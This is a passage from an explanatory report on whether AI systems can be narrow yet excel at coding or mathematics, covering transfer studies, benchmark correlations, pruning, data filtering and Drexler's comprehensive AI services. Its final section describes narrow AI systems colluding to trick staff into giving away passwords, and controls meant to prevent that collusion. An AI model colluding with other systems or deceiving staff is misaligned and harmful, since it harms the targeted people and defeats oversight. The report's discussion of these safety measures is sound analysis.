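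Training first on code helped less than training first on graphs. Models trained on code versions of the problems and then on plain language planned worse than models given half as much training, all in plain language. In a separate mathematics experiment, training first on Python versions of the problems raised the score from 38.5 to 43.5 per cent, but that is a difference of ten answers on 200 questions.

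These models are small and had little training. Companies train the largest models on code and plain language together, so the failure may be less common in those models. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that a model automatically learns an abstract skill from code that it can use anywhere.

### Shared steps, hidden abilities and answer formats

How much transfer should worry someone who wants a narrow coding system depends on why it happens.

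Code and other subjects may share reasoning steps. A programmer must track a variable as its value changes, much as a reader of detective stories must track who has the key. If learning to do this in code also teaches a system to do it in stories, a system that becomes a good programmer will also get better at following stories.

Petty and colleagues have some evidence for this. Logical formulas look like code, so training on code might have helped their models only to write formulas with correct syntax. To test this, they counted how often the models closed every bracket they had opened. Models trained on more code were generally no better at closing brackets, but they gave more correct answers, so they had apparently learned something about how the parts of a sentence fit together. The transfer between mathematics and programming in *Breaking Barriers* also suggests that the two share steps.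 However, the models that Lin and colleagues trained often failed to transfer a procedure even when the steps were identical.

Alternatively, the later training may teach little reasoning but get the model to use abilities it already has. None of LIMO's 817 training examples was about houses, so they probably didn't teach it to solve logic puzzles about houses. But they did teach it to write more before answering. Its average response on LogiQA grew from 414 tokens to 2,303, and in the example that Zhou and colleagues print, it uses the extra space to recheck its intermediate steps and try other lines of reasoning.

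The comparison between long and short solutions supports this explanation, because the mathematics was the same in both. The results in *Breaking Barriers* also support it. After training on mathematics, the model that had already learned to reason at length did slightly worse on average in other subjects, while the one that hadn't did slightly better.

If this is the main cause, the broad abilities come from pretraining, and the training in mathematics only makes them easier to use. A company that trained a general model to program would still get a model that reasons better about other things. But it could not conclude that programming had created those abilities, or that a model trained from scratch on code would acquire them.

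Some transfer may not involve reasoning. A base model has only learned to continue text. When asked a multiple-choice question, it may ramble or invent a second question, and a scoring program that looks for a single letter will mark it wrong. Almost any later training can fix this. For example, the original model scored 10.7 on ACPBench, far below the 25 expected from random guessing if each question has four options. All three trained copies that Huan and colleagues report on scored between 65 and 69. One of them had learned from short solutions and improved by less than five points on average in mathematics. Because its ACPBench score rose about as much as the others', better mathematical reasoning can't explain the jump.

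Answer format may also explain some of the losses. The fine-tuned copy's score on a test of spotting invented statements fell from 35.7 to 2.3. A model that had forgotten the facts could still score much higher than that by guessing. The fine-tuned copy had probably started writing out its reasoning where the test required a verdict. It may still have all the facts, so heavy training in one subject may not make a model safely ignorant of others.

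Models can also learn format from code during pretraining. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) offers an explanation of why small models that have read a lot of code more readily make tool calls, the structured messages with which a model operates other software. These messages consist largely of brackets, colons and quotation marks, which are common in code and rare in prose. In code, a model also sees billions of examples of opening brackets and quotation marks being closed. Getting the format right is a modest skill compared with reasoning, but an agent can't do much without it, so it may add more to what a model can do in practice than several points on a logic test.

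All three causes seem to contribute, in different proportions at different stages of training. Shared steps probably account for some of the benefit of code in pretraining, at least for tasks with formal answers. After pretraining, most of the transfer seems to come from better use of existing abilities and better formatting. That would also explain why the transfer is weaker in law and medicine, where reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned.

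### What transfer says about the needs of coding

These studies measure how training on code affects general reasoning, whereas the claim that coding requires general intelligence is about how much coding depends on general reasoning. Even if learning to code made a model better at every kind of reasoning, that would not show that coding uses every kind.

A model could learn useful habits from code even if it were possible to write excellent code without most of the model's other abilities. Similarly, rowing makes people better at running by strengthening the heart, but many people who can't run can still row.

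Evidence that general training improves a narrow skill would not by itself show that the skill requires such training. In *Breaking Barriers*, the copy of the model trained on questions from other fields became significantly better at mathematics, but training directly on mathematics is a much more obvious way to get the same improvement.

In the pretraining experiments, Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models on 200 billion tokens each, with shares of code ranging from zero to 100 per cent. Scores on simple programming tests rose steadily with the share of code and did not fall when the data contained no ordinary text. A small model therefore seems to write short functions at least as well without being taught about the rest of the world. This hardly settles the matter for software engineering, because the tests resemble writing the few lines that fixed the double charge far more than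 finding out what had gone wrong. The code also contained comments in English, so even the model trained only on code was exposed to some prose.

A better experiment would reverse the design that Petty and colleagues used. They held the amount of text fixed, added code, and compared the results with those of models trained on the same amount of extra text. To learn what coding needs, researchers would hold the amount of code fixed, add text about everything else, and compare the results with those of models trained on the same amount of extra code. If training on history and biology improved a model's programming more than training on more programs did, broad training would provide something that code can't easily supply.

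The researchers would then have to repeat this with larger models, more data, and harder tasks than writing short functions. If the models trained only on code kept catching up as they grew, competence at those tasks would not require broad training. If they levelled off well below the others, however much code they were trained on, that would be good evidence that competence does require broad training, though not that the requirement is strict.

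Language would complicate the comparison. A model that had read only code might fail a task because it couldn't understand the request, even if it could have written the program. Researchers could control for this by giving each task twice, once as an ordinary ticket and once as a precise specification with tests. The port of Bun from Zig to Rust came close to having such a specification, while the ticket about double charges was an ordinary one. A model trained only on code might do well on specifications and badly on tickets. In that case programming itself would not need much breadth, but whoever wrote the specifications still would.

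Training a very large model on code alone also faces a practical obstacle, because good code is scarcer than prose. After filtering, Aryabumi and colleagues had about 139 billion tokens of code from the web and 503 billion of text. A developer may run out of good code long before running out of prose, and might then need the prose simply to have enough data. Broad text would then be necessary for a strong coding model, but more code, or synthetic code of good enough quality, could remove that need. Researchers can also test whether coding depends on other abilities by removing unrelated ones from a finished model and seeing whether it can still program.

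## Can a model be strong in one valuable domain and weak elsewhere?

The AI systems that program best are also good at nearly everything else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the leading models for coding and mathematics also know about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. Even models sold for a single field are usually general models with extra tuning.

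A model may need broader skills to become a strong programmer, in which case generality would be a training requirement. Generality may instead be only a cost requirement, because one general model can serve many kinds of customer. Or a narrow model might work perfectly well, but nobody with enough money has wanted one. A customer has little reason to choose a coding model that can't also write emails over an equally good one that can.

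These explanations may all be partly true, but they predict different outcomes for a well-funded team that tried to build a model only for coding. If coding builds on broader skills, the team would fall behind however much it spent. If the obstacle is cost or lack of interest, the team could succeed, though it might well lose money.

### Contest programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for school students, should suit specialised systems because its problems are fully specified and every program is scored by hidden tests. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two ways of entering a model in the contest.

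OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 contest from o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering. It continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. For each part of a problem, the model wrote 10,000 programs and code to generate 256 random test inputs. The procedure grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all the inputs. Grouping helps because correct programs have to agree, while faulty ones tend to fail in different ways. The procedure then ranked the groups and submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest parts.

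OpenAI later tested o3, a newer general model, on the same problems without this procedure. It collected 1,024 attempts at each problem and submitted the 50 that used the most computation. The table also gives ratings based on simulated contests from Codeforces, a competition website.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 points, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | – |
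| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. o1-ioi scored 362 when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, so it could often write a winning program but not identify it among its attempts. o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. On some problems, it wrote a slow, simple solution and compared the outputs with those of its faster solution.

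The hand-built procedure added about 400 points to o1-ioi's rating, and o3, the next general model, beat it by another 500 without the procedure. This suggests that a lead gained by specialised engineering may not last long. But o1-ioi was itself a general model with extra tuning, so the result doesn't show that general models beat narrow ones. OpenAI also trained o3 with far more computing power, so the comparison doesn't show how well a specialised version of o3 would have done.

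Specialised methods still help when the underlying model stays the same. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar grouping procedure to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level at IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a complete process for specialising language models in contest programming, from collecting problems to having the model repeatedly correct its own programs. Both projects improved existing language models at contests and did not try to weaken them elsewhere.

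### Formal provers

In mathematics, general-purpose models compete with systems that look narrower. A formal prover writes proofs in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Developers can therefore train a prover by trial and error, much as Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

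AlphaProof needed millions of formal statements to practise on, and a general model helped to supply them, so it isn't an example of strong mathematics achieved without a general model. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the AlphaProof paper, a translator based on Google's Gemini turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million statements in Lean. This doesn't show that training such a system requires a general model, since another team might manage with human translators or with statements generated by a simpler program.

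In 2025 a version of Gemini itself reached the gold-medal standard at the same olympiad, according to an announcement that *Discover and Prove* (2026) cites. Formal provers have also kept improving. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for university students, and that a third solved 11. AxiomProver has also proved open research conjectures. These results show that formal proof is still competitive, but a system that writes only Lean can still contain a general language model.

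General models can also find proofs that a formal system such as Lean checks afterwards. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a question that Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980 about when a certain infinite sum must be irrational. Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini, solved the main case by itself. The LeanMarathon system later translated the results of the paper on this question into 8,513 lines of Lean.

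The most striking recent scores come from FrontierMath, a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of an earlier version in 2025. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports 48 per cent for an "AI co-mathematician", a team of AI agents for mathematical research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98 per cent for the company's new general model, which OpenAI also calls the best available at software engineering, science and professional work.

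These scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 per cent of its problems. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier Tier 4 test, with their solutions. Even so, changes in the problem set alone can't easily explain a rise from 13 to 98 per cent.

On FrontierMath, a model submits its answer as a short Python function, and nobody checks the reasoning. A formal prover that can only prove statements it is given couldn't take the test as it stands, so the result doesn't show that general models beat formal provers. It does show that one general model can reach the top in mathematics and programming at once, so broad ability evidently doesn't prevent a model from excelling in a particular field. It is harder to tell whether excelling requires broad ability,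 because nobody has reported spending as much money on a math model trained without general text.

### Why scores rise together

A model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on others, which suggests that coding ability is related to other abilities. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. But Epoch AI's notes on the analysis reverse these two figures, so the difference is not very reliable.

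Psychologists have long known a similar pattern in people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" lay behind it. Researchers often measure the pattern by principal component analysis. They put every test on the same scale, then look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. This sum is the first component. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, its share of the variation is

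[1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] / *K*

Five unrelated tests would give a share of 20 per cent. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be 60 per cent, and at a correlation of 0.875 it would be 90 per cent.

A single general factor explains much of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical studies of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method and found 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a more varied collection. However, the *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and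 language modelling.

A shared cause outside the models can make their scores in different domains rise together without a single underlying ability driving them all. Correlated scores therefore don't rule out a model that is good only at coding. Suppose a company releases a new model every year, and each year buys more French text and more algebra problems for training. If three successive models score 20, 50 and 80 in French and 25, 45 and 85 in algebra, the correlation is 0.98, even if the models' French and algebra abilities have nothing in common. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among primary school children because both increase with age.

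Real comparisons of models have this problem. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models so far apart in time would rank similarly on almost any test. Krakauer adds that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. The benchmarks can also be too similar. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor even stronger than the human one, but declined to call it artificial general intelligence, partly for this reason.

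One remedy is to compare only models from the same period. When Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent for the next six months, and 64 per cent after that, when developers had begun training models to reason at length. The decline suggests growing specialisation, but the last group contained only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways. The first component would therefore take a large share even if their scores were random.

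Krakauer also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a test of writing short programs and a test of difficult general knowledge. This is weak evidence that a model can program well without broad general knowledge, because the correlation may rest on as few as five models. Recent models also score near the maximum on the programming test, which leaves little variation to compare.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. A model that is strong only at programming would be possible in the contingent world, and cheaper to train than a general model.

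Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker component that it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were better at operating software, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their overall level would predict. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the gains apparently did not all carry over to other domains. But these models were still broadly capable, and the component was barely distinguishable from noise. Benchmark scores can't settle the question, because the people comparing the models didn't control how companies trained them.

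### A task that has to be learned in parts

Michaud and colleagues controlled the training by using tiny networks and an artificial task. They wanted to know when a network can learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone.

The task uses strings of ones and zeros. Some digits act as switches, and each switch has its own set of positions in the rest of the string. When one switch is on, the network has to output the parity of the digits at that switch's positions, meaning whether the number of ones there is odd or even. When several switches are on, it has to output the parity across all their positions together. Michaud and colleagues call a problem atomic if one switch is on and composite if several are.

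Suppose two switches, A and B, are followed by the digits 1 0 1 1 0 1. Switch A covers positions 1, 2 and 5, which contain one 1, so if only A is on, the answer is odd. Switch B covers positions 3, 4 and 6, which contain three 1s, so if only B is on, the answer is also odd. With both on, there are four 1s and the answer is even. A network that can already solve A and B separately has an easy way to solve the composite problem, because the total is even when the two answers match and odd when they differ.

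The network is trained only on strings and their correct answers, with no indication of which positions belong to which switch. If it computes parity from all but one of the relevant positions, it still does no better than guessing, because the missing digit has an even chance of changing the answer.

The main experiment had four switches and 64 other digits, and each switch covered four positions. An atomic problem therefore depended on 4 digits and the composite problem on 16. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Networks don't try the possibilities one by one, but these counts are a rough guide to how much harder the composite problem is to learn directly.

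Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four atomic problems and the composite one. Within two billion samples, 27 of them learned the composite problem, most of them within 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained only on the composite problem, and none had learned it after two billion samples. They had seen at least as many composite examples as the successful networks, so more practice on the composite problem did not make up for the lack of training on its parts.

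These networks had two hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Michaud and colleagues think that the first layer learned to solve the atomic problems and the second combined the answers, so that the composite problem involved only 4 intermediate results instead of 16 digits. Networks with a single hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. This result fits the explanation, but the successes suggest that the atomic problems also help in another way, since a network with one hidden layer can't pass the answers on to a second.

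Software engineering may have a similar structure. To fix the double charges in the online shop, the engineer had to combine knowledge of payments, customers and programs. A model trained only on tickets and finished fixes might need impossibly many of them to learn all three. If it had already learned about payments and customers from ordinary text, this training could focus on how they fit together.

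The additional training in the parity experiment covered only the four skills that the composite task combines, so the experiment doesn't show that a model has to learn everything in order to code. If coding works the same way, a developer could in principle identify the simpler skills it depends on and teach only those. In practice nobody has a list of those skills, and training on text about everything is a way to cover them without knowing what they are. Broad training would therefore be necessary until someone has such a list.

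Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects as strong. Their example is self-driving cars, which can learn to drive without first training on a large body of text. AlphaFold also learned to predict protein structures without any general text. The experiment shows that some narrow skills are very hard to learn without broader training, but it remains unclear whether programming is one of them.

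### Cutting a general model down

Even if developers have to train a general model first, they might be able to remove the parts they don't want. Michaud and colleagues found that networks don't usually have a separate group of neurons for each subject. If they did, with one group for Python and another for Roman history, pruning would be easy.

Researchers trained small networks on two separate families of parity problems, then tried to remove the skill of solving one family while keeping the other. They measured how much switching off each neuron changed the network's errors on the wanted problems, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. In some networks this removed the unwanted skill. In others the two skills shared so many neurons that a little training restored part of the unwanted skill, even after the heaviest pruning the wanted skill could survive.

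A change in training before pruning helped. Michaud and colleagues gave the network more practice on the wanted problems, while adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

*R* = Σ √(*θ*₁² + *θ*₂² + …)

Here *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on are the values attached to one neuron, and the sum runs over all the neurons. The penalty discourages keeping a neuron that contributes little, so training tends to shrink all of that neuron's values together. In the paper's detailed example, the network could then be pruned much more heavily, and further training no longer revived the unwanted skill. A developer may therefore be able to separate skills that a network has mixed together, at least in a very small network.

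They next tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, into a small model for Python programming. They deleted parts of the model and trained the rest on Python files until its performance recovered. For comparison, they trained some models on Python from scratch and trained others to copy the predictions of a larger Llama model, a method called distillation.

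Pruning worked best. It needed much less additional training data than the alternatives to produce a model of a given size that predicted the next piece of a Python file with a given accuracy. This is useful to a company that already has a general model, but it isn't a fair test of whether a model needs broad training to be good at Python, because it leaves out the enormous amount of data Meta had already used to train Llama. The pruned models started with whatever remained of what Llama had learned, while the models trained from scratch had to learn everything from the Python files.

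After enough retraining, models that had lost random parts did about as well as models that had lost the parts judged least important for Python. In one comparison, when the carefully pruned model had just regained the original's average prediction error of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model did not keep its Python skills in a distinct set of neurons, or at least not in one their method could find.

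The pruning method may partly explain this result. Testing each part of Llama separately would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated each part's importance with a quick calculation. For neurons, the estimates agreed fairly well with direct tests, with a correlation of 0.80. But the researchers also pruned the channels that carry information between the model's layers, where the correlation was only 0.05, little better than choosing at random. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might do better.

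More importantly, the Python experiment did not test what else the pruned models could do. A model that predicts Python well after losing half its neurons might still answer many questions about Roman history. If random pruning works as well as careful pruning, the pruning mainly makes the model smaller, and any narrowing must come from retraining on Python. But the studies of transfer showed that heavy training in one subject can lower a model's scores in others without erasing the underlying knowledge. The experiment therefore shows how to make a small specialised model efficiently, but it does not show that the model is weak in other subjects.

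Michaud and colleagues connect the problem to an open question about how these models work. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should in principle be able to transfer the few that programming needs into a smaller network. If all its abilities come from one general method of reasoning, there may be no separate programming skills to transfer, and a narrow model that programs as well as a general one could be very hard to build.

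### Leaving a subject out

A developer can also keep a subject out of a model by removing text about it from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could help someone cause serious harm. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data.

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter version discarded all of these, about 8 per cent of the main pretraining documents. In a milder version, used for the last part of training, a small AI model examined the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about the removed subject, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge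 of other academic subjects.

This ignorance was also hard to undo. Developers often try to suppress a dangerous ability after training, but a few hundred more training steps can usually restore it. The filtered models' ignorance persisted through up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, probably because they had no hidden ability to restore and had to learn the subject from the beginning.

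Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine from training data while trying to preserve related knowledge, especially biology. Filtering whole documents is less precise, since a paragraph about medicine may appear in a long article about something else. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities.

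Rathi and Radford calculated how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one did. At the largest size, it needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered model. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth, a much weaker effect. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, though companies now sell models far larger than any in this experiment.

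Filtering training data keeps a model from memorizing facts about a subject, but the model can still use those facts when it reads them. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested could answer questions about the missing subject when given a passage containing the answer. A coding agent with internet access could likewise look up much of what its developer had left out.

### One missing subject or only one subject

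A general model that lacks one subject is very different from a model limited to one. O'Brien and colleagues removed less than a tenth of the documents. To make a code-only model from Llama 3's pretraining data, a developer would have had to discard 83 per cent of it.

We can't predict from the good results for small gaps what would happen to coding after such a large cut. If medicine is not a prerequisite for programming, a model can lose it and still program well. But the discarded 83 per cent would also include the text from which a model learns what customers mean, how businesses work and why people complain. Removing all of it could leave the model in the same position as the networks that practised only the composite parity problem.

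Subjects are also easier to filter out of training data than general skills. Text about a disease contains distinctive words that a filter can find. Text that teaches persuasion, deception or long-term planning is spread through novels, court judgments and business emails, and much of it never names these skills. Filtering therefore works better against dangers that come from particular knowledge, such as help with building a weapon, than against loss of control. A general model that lacks medical knowledge can still plan, deceive and use computers, and is almost as intelligent as before in Bengio and colleagues' terms.

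Distillation could combine the two approaches. A developer would suppress unwanted abilities in a general model, then train a new model to copy its outputs. In theory, the new model would learn the abilities the first model still shows but not the suppressed ones. O'Brien and colleagues cite a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues, but it tested only models of up to 500 million parameters.

So far, researchers have shown that a general model can do without a subject. They have also built models with only one competence, such as predicting protein structures. Nobody has shown that a model with only one competence can program or do mathematics as well as the best general models. The pruned Llama models would be easy to test first. Researchers could ask them about Roman history, then train them on history books for a few hundred steps. If the old knowledge came back much faster than a new model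 could learn it, pruning would have hidden the models' broad knowledge without removing it.

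## Could many narrow systems together replace a general one?

Even if no narrow model can program as well as the best general ones, a group of them might. A hospital treats heart disease, repairs lifts, negotiates with drug companies and cooks meals, although no employee can do all of these things. If narrow AI systems could combine in the same way, customers might get a wide range of abilities without anyone having to build a single system that has them all.

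Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, develops this idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He calls his proposal comprehensive AI services.

### A collection that can add to itself

In Drexler's proposal, general intelligence belongs to a collection of AI systems. Each system provides a particular service, such as translating text or designing a bridge. When customers want something that no existing service can do, they turn to a service that develops new ones. Because the collection can keep gaining abilities this way, Drexler counts it as generally intelligent, even though it contains no general agent.

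Each request has to reach the right service. Drexler suggests giving every task and every service an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar things get similar lists. Neural networks already represent pictures, sentences and products like this. A common measure of how similar two lists *a* and *b* are is

(*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the lists means only their proportions matter. If no entry is negative, the answer runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical proportions).

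Suppose a water company wants to find leaking pipes with microphones under the street. In this simplified example, three numbers describe how much a task involves sound, the water network and speech. The company's request is scored (3, 3, 0).

| Existing service | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes telephone calls | (3, 0, 3) | 0.50 |
| Predicts pipe failures from age and material | (0, 3, 0) | 0.71 |
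| Detects worn pumps by their sound | (3, 1, 0) | 0.89 |

Real embeddings have tens to thousands of numbers, which a network learns from data. Searching them is fast. Drexler cites a method that takes milliseconds to find the 100 embeddings nearest to a given one among more than ten million. The retailer Alibaba uses this method to recommend products.

The pump detector is the closest match, but it can't find leaks. A development service could train it further on recordings of leaking and intact pipes. If that failed, a slower and more expensive service would look for new network designs or training methods. The company would wait longer the first time, and afterwards it would have a leak detector.

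### Research by specialised services

Drexler thinks specialised services could gradually take over AI research too. He reasons that advances in AI will let people automate more human tasks, including those that remain in AI research. Some services would interpret requests and propose designs, while others would train systems, test them and collect feedback from users. AI would improve because some systems build others, without any system rewriting itself. People would move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results.

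Even if AI can automate every human task, including research, it doesn't follow that each system doing the research could be narrow. Drexler's 2019 examples were mostly programs that looked for better network designs among options people had laid out, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 did the engineering well but misjudged when to abandon a bad design, and they ran on general models. Nobody knows how to build a narrow service that decides whether a line of research is worth continuing, although it is easy to name such a service.

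### Broad knowledge, bounded task

A service in Drexler's sense need not be narrow. His favourite example is a system that translates texts. Knowing psychology, history and chemistry would make it a better translator, and Drexler would let it know all of them at a superhuman level. He wants to limit what the system does, so that it has no project beyond translating the text it is given. He also argues that training for efficiency strengthens this focus, because it discourages spending computation on anything else, including plans for world domination.

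Drexler limits a system's actions and goals, two of the three pillars that Bengio and colleagues describe, but not its intelligence. His proposal is much easier to carry out than one that needs truly narrow parts, because developers can use broad pretraining. But its safety depends on how people use the system, and someone else can use the same knowledge for something else. Drexler warns that an autonomous corporation with similar understanding could create enormous risks if it pursued profit without constraint.

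He also does not say how many tasks are as well bounded as translation. Renegotiating the brewery's bottle contract is less well bounded, because a negotiator has to remember last month's conversation, plan the next one, and change what other people do.

### What language models changed

OpenAI released GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, he reviewed the report section by section. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

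In 2019 he had also argued that combining so many abilities in one agent would be needlessly complicated. He now thought that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and he expected people to build them. It did not reassure him that a language model need not have goals, since it can readily play a character who does.

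He kept much of the original view. Developers still adapt models to particular jobs with fine-tuning and prompts, so customers buy services, even when many of those services run on the same model. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be safer or more valuable than an equally capable group of task-focused ones.

The revision matters a great deal for anyone who hoped to make AI safe by limiting each system's knowledge. If one broad model does the work of the translator, the programmer and the negotiator, only instructions and permissions separate the roles, and an operator can change those in minutes.

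### Who divides the work?

Critics of this approach suspect that whatever divides the work and combines the results must have general intelligence. If so, the collection still includes a general system, which uses the narrow ones as tools.

Drexler compares a group of narrow systems to an organisation. A chemical company employs chemists, mechanical engineers, accountants and salespeople, and the knowledge needed to coordinate them overlaps only a little with what each of them knows. Some neural networks have a similar structure. In a 2017 translation network, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of the thousands of small "experts", which had specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects.

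In both examples, the division of work was already settled. Chemical companies have had generations to learn which departments they need, and the network learned its division from a huge number of sentences. An unfamiliar problem has not yet been divided up. The ticket "Some customers say we charged them twice" most resembles a request for refunds, so a router that relied on similarity would probably send it to a refund service. That service might pay back customers whose banks had already returned the money, and would leave the fault unfixed. To divide the job properly, somebody had to suspect that it also involved banking apps, the shop's server and the accountants' report.

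The person who suspected these things did not need to know how to write the fix. A coordinator seems to need breadth more than depth, with enough knowledge of each field to see when that field matters and to recognise when a specialist's answer makes no sense. Such breadth falls short of general intelligence, but it requires a broad world model, which is a large part of what advocates of narrow systems wanted to avoid.

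A developer could also split up the coordination, with one service proposing how to divide a job and others checking the proposal for mistakes. But a checker with no information about accountants would not detect that the plan had left them out, so the checkers would need broad knowledge instead. The objection is therefore strong for unfamiliar work but weak for routine work, where people can decide once how to divide the job and then reuse the plan.

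### The price of handovers

A single system may also be cheaper and faster, because it doesn't have to hand work to other systems. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps and lets AI carry out neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain.

Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person four hours. AI can do five of them instantly, but every handover between AI and a person takes an hour. If AI does the first five steps, the job takes 21 hours: 20 of human work and one for the handover. If AI does every other step, there are nine handovers and the job takes 29 hours, even though AI does the same number of steps. Demirer and colleagues find that firms are more likely to use AI for a step when they use it for the neighbouring ones. The time lost to handovers favours a system that can do a run of steps adequately over one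 that does a single step very well.

Handovers between AI services take much less time, but mistakes still accumulate. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which the quality of the whole job is the product of the qualities of its separate tasks. If a job passes through 50 services that each get their part right 99 per cent of the time, and nobody corrects the errors, the whole job is right only 61 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a general system that carries out 50 steps. However, a system that has seen the whole job may notice at step 40 that step 3 was wrong, which a service that has seen only step 40 can't do.

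In other cases narrow services are cheaper. A small model costs less to run than a large one, so a company that repeats the same task a million times a day can soon recover the small model's development cost. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) estimate that individual firms could profitably automate about 11 per cent of the work exposed to computer vision, measured by pay. They estimate a much higher share if suppliers sell the systems across the whole economy, because many customers then share the fixed costs. A general model is the natural choice for a task that comes up once, because nobody will pay to develop a narrow service for it unless development becomes very cheap.

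### Collusion and accidents

Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow systems could collude. A system that can only write code and another that can only write persuasive emails might each be fairly harmless, but together they could trick a company's staff into giving away their passwords and then use those passwords to break in.

Drexler thinks developers can prevent collusion between systems fairly easily. They can have several different systems propose answers and several others criticise them, so that a single honest critic is enough to expose a deception. They can also use fixed copies with no memory of earlier problems, and give each copy only the information its task requires. Such a system can't build trust with a partner or return a favour. It doesn't know who else is taking part, so proposing a conspiracy would be risky.

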